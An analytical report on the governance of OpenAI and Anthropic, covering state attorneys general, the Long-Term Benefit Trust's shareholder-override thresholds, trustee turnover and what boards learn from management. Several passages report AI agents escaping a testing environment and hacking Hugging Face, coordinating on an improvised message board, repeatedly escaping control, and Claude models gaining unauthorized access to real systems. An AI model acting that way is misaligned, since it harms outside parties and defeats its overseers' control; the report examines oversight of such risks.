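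The argument for the restructuring starts with how little the board's old powers achieved. In 2023 the board had the legal power to overrule anyone at OpenAI, but when it fired Sam Altman, it had to agree to his return within five days. Staff are less likely to revolt over one delayed model than over the firing of a CEO. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back.

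His testimony is the best evidence that the check has some effect. It also weakens the claim by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that nonprofit control is "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or for how long. Managers may have accepted the delays because they were short, or because they had doubts about the models too.

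The committee also had the power to halt a release before the recapitalization, and the agreement with California only confirmed it. Defenders can fairly point to OpenAI's new written obligations to two states, including the rule that shareholders' interests must play no part in safety decisions.

How much of the check on OpenAI was lost therefore depends on the starting point. The loss was large compared with the nonprofit's legal powers in 2019, but much smaller compared with what the board could actually do after the staff had defeated it. By that second comparison, the committee may even have gained some power over releases.

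The attorneys general's effect is less in doubt. Without them, OpenAI might well have carried out its December 2024 plan, which would have almost completely removed the nonprofit's check on the business. Fried and Reiter also think state regulation made it hard for OpenAI to curb its guardians, but they see this partly as a problem because investors are still exposed to directors who might overreach, as in 2023.

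### Musk's lawsuit and xAI

Musk had tried to stop the restructuring in court. Before the trial, the judge indicated that she had the power to block it if Musk had standing, meaning a legal right to bring the claim. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury ruled against him.

The verdict in Musk's suit left the recapitalization in place. It did not establish that the new structure serves the public or that the Foundation's directors have done their duty, and it did not release OpenAI from its promises to Delaware and California. Both states took action against the company later that year. The case also shows why it matters who can sue, since a private critic of a charity may spend years arguing about standing, while an attorney general represents the public by law.

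Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024 with far less trouble than OpenAI had in restructuring. The change drew so little notice that Altman's letter to OpenAI's staff in May 2025 still called xAI a benefit corporation. No nonprofit controlled xAI, so attorneys general had no charity to protect. OpenAI's change took more than a year of review and negotiation, and OpenAI had to drop the central part of its plan.

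xAI had less to give up than OpenAI. It had no overseers who could overrule Musk, and it lost only a duty to balance interests, which the public could not have enforced anyway. But if OpenAI had been an ordinary public benefit corporation from the start, its investors and managers could have removed its public mission in much the same way. The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, long before anyone was negotiating over its profits.

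### The attorneys general since the deal

The conditions faced their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May and that some OpenAI staff had noticed. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about these warning signs.

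The committee's power to halt releases didn't help here, because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can intervene only if it learns of a problem in time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Two weeks later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson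 replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards.

The suit shows that Bonta is willing to confront OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the nonprofit structure. He is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses that no charity controls, so he could have brought a similar case against xAI.

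Bonta also seems to have trouble getting information. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. He says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but will not give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, he is not getting the information he needs from the regular meetings OpenAI promised in 2025, and he has the same problem as the directors who could not rely on Altman's reports in 2023.

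The next test may be OpenAI's stock market listing, which Fried thought might lead the company to ask for changes to the 2025 agreement. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. In September, Not For Private Gain knew of no charter amendment since the restructuring and no step that would have required notice to the states. No request to change the agreement had become public by early December, though OpenAI could make one privately.

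OpenAI would be asking at an awkward time, because one of the two offices is suing it and the other is investigating it. Either could refuse or demand new safeguards in return. But voters choose both attorneys general, so if OpenAI can postpone its listing, it can wait for successors who are easier to persuade.

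## Shareholder votes that can override Anthropic's trust

Two attorneys general can challenge attempts to weaken the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. No public official has that role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because Anthropic set it up under a Delaware law for trusts with noncharitable purposes. The trust depends for its protection on the voting rules in its own documents. Those rules include a way for shareholders to change the trust over the trustees' objections, which Anthropic calls a failsafe and its critics call a kill switch.

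How much the failsafe weakens the trust depends on how many votes are needed to use it and who holds them. The November 2026 stock market listing changed who holds the votes and may have changed how many are needed.

### What Anthropic's lawyers described

In 2023 Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make an amendment that materially alters the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders both consent.
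- The trustees and the company's directors both consent. This option ended once the trustees could elect a majority of the board, presumably because they could otherwise have enlarged their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.
- A supermajority of the stockholders votes for the change, whether or not the trustees agree. This is the failsafe.

The same processes cover the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. The required supermajority grows over time, so changes are easier to make while the trust is new. The lawyers reasoned that experience with the trust would accumulate and that commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

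The lawyers also said that the trustees can be sued by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough. Anthropic set it up this way because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. The holding period may be meant to deter investors who buy shares just to attack the trust.

Enforcing a trust differs from amending it because a court would hold the trustees to the existing terms. According to Morley and colleagues, those terms require trustees to use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of people it affects. They don't tell trustees to put safety first, so a stockholder could argue that trustees who ignored profit had broken them. How a court would respond is hard to guess, but trustees thinking of blocking something very profitable would have to consider that argument.

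### From 75% to 85%

The lawyers gave no figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and quoted the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could override the trust in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its full power to elect directors.

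| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1:** all voting shares together | 75% | 85% |
| **Route 2:** founders' voting common shares, | more than half | 75% |
| *and* Series A preferred shares, | more than half | 50% |
| *and* other voting preferred shares | more than half | 75% |

Preferred shares are the kind venture investors usually buy, and Series A was an early funding round. Non-voting preferred shares did not count toward either route, and the trust's own shares did not count toward Route 1.

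Route 2 could succeed with far fewer votes than the 85% figure suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that founders have 30 of every 100 votes, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 40, and staff and everyone else 20. Before November 2025, just over 40 votes could have changed the trust if they were spread correctly across the first three groups. Afterwards, changing it took 57.5 votes (22.5 from founders, 5 from Series A and 30 from other preferred holders). The 20 votes held by staff and everyone else made no difference.

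Route 2 always needed the founders' support. They could also block Route 1 if they held more than 15% of the votes, as they do in this example. In that case, no group of investors could have overridden the trust against the founders' wishes. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the founders actually held more than 15%, because the charter didn't show who owned which shares.

Changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required approval from 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so at least two of the three directors chosen by the trust had to agree. On today's board of seven, the same rule would require six votes, including at least three of the trust's four directors. AI Lab Watch considered this strong protection against changes to the charter, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement, a separate, unpublished document.

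### An override missing from the charter

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, while preparing to go public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no provision in the new version that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones, but only with the consent of both the trust and supermajorities of several share classes. Any remaining failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private when loops wrote on October 7.

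This inference is more plausible because, under Delaware law, only the board can propose a charter amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. A failsafe that stockholders can use without the trustees would therefore work much better through a document other than the charter.

The trust can be vulnerable even if the charter contains no override. If stockholders can rewrite the trust agreement, they may be able to replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. New trustees could then elect new directors and consent to whatever charter amendments the stockholders wanted, all in compliance with the charter and without the original trustees' agreement.

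The trust agreement seems to have become public later that month. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus on October 26.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". In his one-line takeaway, he doesn't give a voting threshold or say whether public shareholders have any part in the decision. The exact rule for amending or ending the trust since the listing is therefore unconfirmed. The 85% figure comes from an older charter and may no longer apply.

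Route 2 almost certainly did not survive in its old form, because it depended on majorities of Series A and other preferred shares. Preferred shares normally turn into common shares when a company goes public, and all five classes in Anthropic's new structure are common stock.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the new classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
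|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

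The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had before, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. They needed the extra votes because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei's stake was only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

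Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as Class A, according to Lichtenberg. Their share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

The listing also changed who elects the directors. According to loops, common stockholders previously elected two of the seven (Dario and Daniela Amodei), investors with voting preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. Now the founders' majority normally decides all three seats that the trust doesn't fill, so outside investors have lost the seat they controlled.

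Investors had also lost a less obvious power in the charter. Earlier versions required some decisions, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either the preferred investors' director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's directors would have fallen just short of that on their own, since three directors out of five make 60% and four out of seven make 57%. The version that loops read no longer had this rule, although loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

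Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the final prospectus imposes an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats. Without that seat, the trust has three of seven directors, so whoever gives the approval can affect whether the trust has a majority.

Employees may have a part in this, because their Class E shares give them a vote on what Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) calls "specified protections". If the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's candidate for the deciding seat, and a refusal leads to an employee vote, then employees would settle disputes between the company and the trust over that seat. The threat to the trust would be much greater if the committee could refuse every candidate with no vote afterwards.

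The trust lost its majority on Anthropic's board in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a director it had elected, resigned. It had not replaced him by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months the trust's directors could not outvote management without another director's support. They could not have dismissed Amodei on their own either, since a tied vote would have left him in his job even if a conflict of interest barred him from breaking the tie.

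### How many votes would an override take?

Let *q* be the threshold for an override and *f* the founders' share of the votes. Any group with more than 1 − *q* of the votes can block an override, so at 85% it takes just over 15%. If the founders want the override, the fraction of all other votes they need is

> (*q* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

With 50.1% of the votes, the founders would need the support of about 70% of Class A (34.9 of the other 49.9 percentage points) to reach an 85% threshold, and about half of Class A to reach 75%.

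| | Class A votes needed at 75% | Class A votes needed at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share counts, and they are in favor | about 50% | about 70% |
| Founders' share counts, and they are deadlocked | 75% | 85% |
| Founders' share counts, and they are against | impossible | impossible |
| Founders' share does not count | 75% | 85% |

The founders' share would count under the old charter, which included all stock "entitled to vote generally" apart from the trust's. But Anthropic may have written a new rule. If only Class A counts, the founders still have some votes because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg puts these at about 240 million each and reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%.

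The founders' 10% stake gives them a larger share of the votes, because many other shares are non-voting. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds about another 5%, also in Class N. At least a third of the stock therefore has no vote, and the founders' 10% comes to about 15% of the voting Class A shares.

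The founders' combined stake is almost exactly the size needed to block an override at 85%. The estimate is too rough to show whether they could block one now, and their stake will probably shrink. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 3% of Class A between them. They may still be able to vote some of the donated shares, since Rijo found that Amodei has irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities.

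Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they can neither block an override nor help pass one. If every share carried one vote, their combined 28% could block an override at either threshold. Voting shareholders can therefore pass an override while owning less of the company than the threshold suggests. If only Class A counts, 85% of the votes represents about 57% of the company. If the founders' share also counts and they are in favor, 70% of Class A represents about 47%, so the supermajority could consist of people who own less than half of Anthropic.

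The number of Class A shares can grow without any amendment, because Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares this way, the same 10% stake would be about 11% of Class A instead of 15%. It would no longer be nearly large enough to block a vote that requires 85% approval.

Partners without votes can still influence Anthropic through their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so it could put financial pressure on the company if a safety decision reduced sales. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

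The old thresholds counted all outstanding voting shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. If the founders needed 70% of Class A but the owners of only 75% took part, about 93% of those who voted would have to be in favor. Anthropic sold an enormous number of shares to the public, and many small shareholders never vote, so low turnout could protect the trust even if most investors wanted to remove it. At a 75% threshold, the founders would need only about two thirds of those taking part.

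### From investors to founders and staff

These figures suggest that the founders now have more control over the override than investors do. If the founders' stake counts toward the override, investors cannot change the trust without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees, outside investors may not have a vote. The prospectus also warns that Class A holders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. This suggests that their votes don't usually decide whether an override passes, though "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

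The trust is probably safer from investors as a result. Suppose Anthropic's growth stops and a hedge fund persuades most shareholders that the trust is to blame. The fund cannot use the failsafe as long as the founders disagree. Before the listing, it might have been able to if the founders held less than 15% of the votes.

But the trust is also supposed to check the founders. Its directors oversee Amodei, who is one of the people who could vote to change it. An override is most likely to pass when the founders and investors both want something profitable that the trust's directors refuse to allow, which is also when the public most needs the trust.

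An employee vote could help in such a dispute, because employees may know about dangers that shareholders don't. But they could also have financial reasons to support their founders, as OpenAI's staff did when they supported Altman in 2023.

Rijo reports that employees who leave Anthropic for a competitor lose their Class E voting shares. OpenAI's staff faced no such rule. The rule seems sensible because it stops rivals' employees from voting on Anthropic's governance. But if the people most worried about safety leave for other AI companies, as several did at OpenAI, they lose their votes, and the employees who remain may be more willing to overrule the trust.

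### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman had raised this possibility in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, before he saw the charter. Anthropic had disclosed that stockholders could overrule the trust but not how many it would take. Stein-Perlman worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily reach the threshold. Even if they never overruled the trust, he argued, the possibility might stop the trustees from doing anything investors disliked.

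He also suspected that Anthropic kept the percentages private because they would look bad, since it could have published them with little trouble. A commenter on the post suggested instead that the trust might be strong enough to alarm people who remembered OpenAI's board crisis. But major investors presumably knew the terms already, so secrecy would have done little to reassure them.

Later disclosures addressed some of these worries. Amazon and Google have no general votes, and the 85% threshold is high. Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable. Someone also told him that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules. His concern about investors was stronger before November 2025 than it is now. His more general point, that people with the power to change the trust can influence it without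 using that power, applies equally to founders.

Other commenters objected to the word "powerless". One argued that it should apply only if investors could trivially stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance with a simple majority, and put the chance of this below 5%. This commenter compared the trust to an American president, who is not powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Another replied that the veto is worth very little if a disciplined opposition has the votes to override it every time.

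They also disagreed about what happened at OpenAI. During the 2023 crisis, prediction markets often gave Altman less than a 50% chance of returning quickly, which the first commenter took as evidence that the board could have won. The other side replied that traders may not have known how strong Microsoft and the staff were. That reply seems right, because the odds reflected what traders knew at the time and so can't establish whether the board would have won if it had acted differently.

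Anthropic's trust has some power even if shareholders can override it. The trustees can elect directors who dismiss the chief executive, and an override takes time. A public company normally has to give shareholders notice of a vote, while a board can act in an afternoon. Even if an override succeeded, the trust's directors might delay a dangerous model for weeks and force the founders to explain publicly why they wanted to release it. That would have some value, especially if outsiders used the time to examine the danger.

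### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians overreaching, see the override as a strength because guardians who know that others can remove them have a reason to be moderate. This makes investors more willing to fund the company and the arrangement more workable. In Fortune (2026), Fried complained that the Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they wanted to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed."

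Both sides therefore expect trustees to hold back because of the override, and disagree mainly about whether that is good. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what holding back might involve. Let *b* be the benefit to the mission of blocking one decision, and *F* the value of everything the trust could achieve later. Suppose that blocking the decision carries a probability *p* of an override that reverses the block and ends the trust's influence. Trustees who care only about the mission should want their directors to block it if

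> (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *F*) > *F*, which means *p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *F*)

If the trust's future is worth 40 and the block is worth 10, the trustees should go ahead only if the chance of an override is below 20%. If the block would prevent something much worse and is worth 100, they should accept a risk of up to about 71%. If no override were possible, they would favor any block that helped the mission even slightly, whatever it cost investors.

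This partly supports Fried and Reiter. Sensible trustees would accept many small defeats and save their power for serious danger, which may be what the public should want. Anthropic wrote that it designed the structure for "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company.

But *p*, the chance of an override, will usually rise with the amount of money at stake. Suppose a dangerous model could earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and the founders, staff and shareholders all want to release it. If *p* is 90%, the trustees in the example should allow the release, even though blocking it would be worth 100. The possibility of an override would then make them moderate when moderation is disastrous. They could still resign publicly, but that would leave others to decide whether to release the model.

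The trustees might not have to make such a choice, because the threat can influence them much earlier, when they fill a vacant board seat. They can avoid conflict by choosing somebody the founders like. That director may discourage managers from bringing a risky plan to the board, or may sincerely agree with the plan. Nobody has to voice the threat or call a vote. From outside, this would look the same as a company whose founders and trustees agree because the founders are being careful.

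Fried and Reiter's argument is most convincing when the people with the override have different interests from the people the trust supervises. Investors who can remove reckless trustees may reassure other investors while leaving the trust free to restrain management. The argument is weaker if the founders control the override, because the trustees then have to avoid antagonizing the people they are supposed to check. A stronger safeguard would let the founders block investors' attempts to override the trust but would not count the founders' votes in favor of an override. The trust would still answer to shareholders, but its directors could oppose Amodei without him and his co-founders supplying half the votes needed to overrule them.

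## Checks that weaken while their rules stay the same

A shareholder vote to override Anthropic's trust would at least be visible. A check can also weaken without a vote or a change to the charter, because of who joins the checking body, how much managers tell its members, or where the important decisions take place. These changes are hard to interpret because they also happen for ordinary reasons, such as trustees taking new jobs or managers forgetting to pass on information.

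### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees elect their successors, but Anthropic said in 2023 that its board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviewing. A May 2024 Time article, quoted by a commenter on AI Lab Watch's post, says the company's executives chose them. The executives looked for expertise in the fields the co-founders thought important: AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in the selection could help preserve Anthropic's mission, but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence.

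The company still has a say in who becomes a trustee. Trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic (2026). In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, the national security expert Richard Fontaine mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as with the trust. It is sensible for a candidate to meet the people he will oversee, but trustees who want a colleague the founders can work with will tend to pass over anyone the founders dislike. The founders can therefore influence the choice without a veto.

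| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson become the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research institute he runs | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for the US government's AI Safety Institute | 3 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 |
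| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

Only Shah remains from the first group. Between December 2023 and October 2026, about a third of the trust's seats were empty on average.

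Some of this turnover reflects well on the trust, because Matheny and Christiano both left jobs that might have conflicted with their other work. A good candidate may also need months to sell shares in a competitor or finish a government post, and a poor trustee could do more harm than an empty seat. These reasons explain a gap of a few months better than the year and a half the trust took to fill its first vacancy.

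Vacancies also give the remaining members more influence. If a simple majority is enough, two people can choose the next member of a three-person trust. Since terms last only a year, they can also remove a colleague without accusing them of anything, by not renewing the term. The same rule lets a healthy trust drop a member who has become too close to the company.

Cuéllar's departure is harder to explain away because he left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down to take the job, but did not say when they began discussing it or whether he stayed out of the trust's business from then until he left. Trustees may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but that rule doesn't cover the prospect of a well-paid job there.

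This has happened once in three years, and Cuéllar's long career in law and foreign policy made him an obvious candidate. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company. A waiting period between serving on the trust and working for Anthropic would reduce this concern for the next trustee.

### From AI safety to finance and physics

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, and commenters on AI Lab Watch's post counted Matheny as a safety expert too. None of the four trustees in office in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Shah runs a global health organization, and Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Stubbs is best known for helping to discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's prospectus nevertheless lists AI safety first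 among the trustees' areas of expertise.

Anthropic reasonably argues for choosing trustees from a wider range of fields because AI will affect security, health and public institutions as well as technology. The trust mainly picks directors, so it needs good judges of people. A trustee from another field can also still be worried about AI. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's post notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology, so he is presumably used to examining technical claims from people with a commercial interest in them.

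But a trustee can worry a great deal about AI and still be unable to tell what a safety report has left out. Trustees who lack that skill have to rely on Anthropic's own experts or find others. Relying on Anthropic's experts would be a form of capture by dependence, even if every trustee were loyal to the mission.

The directors the trust has chosen are also mostly experienced executives. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names two of them as the members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic points out that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant, since drug companies routinely have to show that a product is safe before selling it. But they have to show this to an outside regulator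 with its own scientists, and the committee has no equivalent.

### The slow use of a power to appoint

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to the Time article, the trust could elect one of five directors in May 2024, two from that July and three from November. The trust used this power slowly. Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined a year later. In April 2026, after Liddell and Narasimhan had joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were a majority.

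Anthropic met its deadline with more than a year to spare, and no published rule required the trust to fill each seat as soon as it could. The trustees may have been happy with the existing board. But for about 17 months, the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board and had not announced one or, apparently, put one in place.

One commenter on AI Lab Watch's post believes that the trust gained control of Daniela Amodei's seat in November 2024 and left her in it, but could not recall a clear source. If this is right, a founder whom the trust was supposed to check held one of the seats the trust controlled.

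Kreps's appointment did not enlarge the board either, because Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, left at the same time. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the post, thought Muehlhauser's departure was innocent but wished someone focused on safety had replaced him. When Kreps left in May 2026, the trust lost its majority, and his seat was still empty in late October.

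The company's new structure also lets a founder help vet directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee.

The committee can challenge the trust over one seat. A Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that it can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated director, or the removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees. (It also puts the vote needed to end the trust at 85% of ordinary shareholders.)

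The trust may have faced further limits before the listing. The charter mentioned a "Voting Agreement" that the trust was party to, and loops thought it might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The agreement was private at the time.

### Directors who oversee themselves at OpenAI

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation's board considers a plan that the company's board has approved, those nine have already taken part in the first decision. The other two would need to persuade at least four of them to change their minds.

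The law doesn't stop the OpenAI Foundation's directors from overruling the company. Jesse Fried told Fortune that the new guardians are "not really constrained any more" than the directors of 2023 were. He worries that they could overreach again, but their freedom to act also matters to people who worry that they will do too little. If the Foundation never overrules the company, it will probably be because its directors don't want to.

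The two exceptions, according to Stokel-Walker, are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who attends OpenAI's company board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI's Foundation therefore gained one of the AI safety specialists that Anthropic's trust had lost.

An advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards should know the company better than the outsiders who misjudged its staff in 2023. Christiano's arrangement looks like a better compromise than either extreme. He can hear the company's discussions without voting on its commercial plans, and vote at the Foundation on whether to stop them. But there are only two such directors, so the full board can easily outvote them.

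Much therefore depends on the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which has its own legal powers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but only if its members know enough to recognize that they should.

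### What the directors don't hear

Helen Toner gave her fullest public account of this problem in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said OpenAI's board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. According to Toner, Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director without a financial interest in the company. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible to know how well those processes worked.

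Altman replied that he significantly disagreed with her recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, based on a model that had been available for about eight months, and said he had discussed release plans with the board. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund and that his ownership was temporary.

His explanation of the launch is plausible. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and managers do not usually consult directors about a minor product. But the launch shows how a board can miss something important without anyone meaning to hide it. If managers decide what to mention, directors hear only about the decisions that managers already recognize as important.

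The claim about safety processes is more serious, because forgetfulness would not usually produce wrong answers on several occasions. Toner acknowledged that Altman could offer a harmless explanation for any single incident, but the accumulation of incidents over years convinced the four directors that they could not believe him. This kind of evidence is hard to present to outsiders because each item looks trivial on its own, which may be part of why the board explained itself so badly in 2023.

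Anthropic tried to avoid the problem by promising regular reports. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's post quoted an early version of Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company would promptly share its safety evaluation results with the board and the trust. A designated employee would also report to them every quarter and point out any deficiencies. This is much better than learning about a launch on Twitter, but that employee works for the managers whose deficiencies the report covers, and the company can revise its policy.

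Directors can also learn about problems directly from staff, if staff are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

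Korbak said OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Korbak also said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has good reason to protect some information, even from an evaluator it trusts, and a researcher can break a rule for an admirable purpose. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were.

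The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. In an invented example, ten people know about a dangerous flaw, and each has a 20% chance of telling a director. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that the board hears about it. If fear for their jobs reduces each person's chance of speaking up to 5%, the chance that the board hears falls to 40%. The directors would have the same powers as before, but no way of noticing that fewer people were talking to them.

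OpenAI could have prevented some of this by having someone independent of management review the dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee would be a natural choice, since dismissals can affect the information it receives.

### Models that never go on sale

A committee's power to block releases does little if the company only uses the model internally. This gap used to be minor, because a company that spent a lot on a model needed to sell it. It matters much more when the company can use the model to write code and do research.

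Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

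OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's answer addresses the problem more directly, because delaying a release does nothing about a model the company already uses internally.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

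Who could stop either company from using such a model internally?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably review internal use of a model, since its remit is not limited to releases. But internal use has no launch date. Researchers may start with a small experiment, give the model more access when it does well, and after some months depend on it for much of their work. Nobody has to ask the committee for permission at any stage unless OpenAI's internal rules require it.

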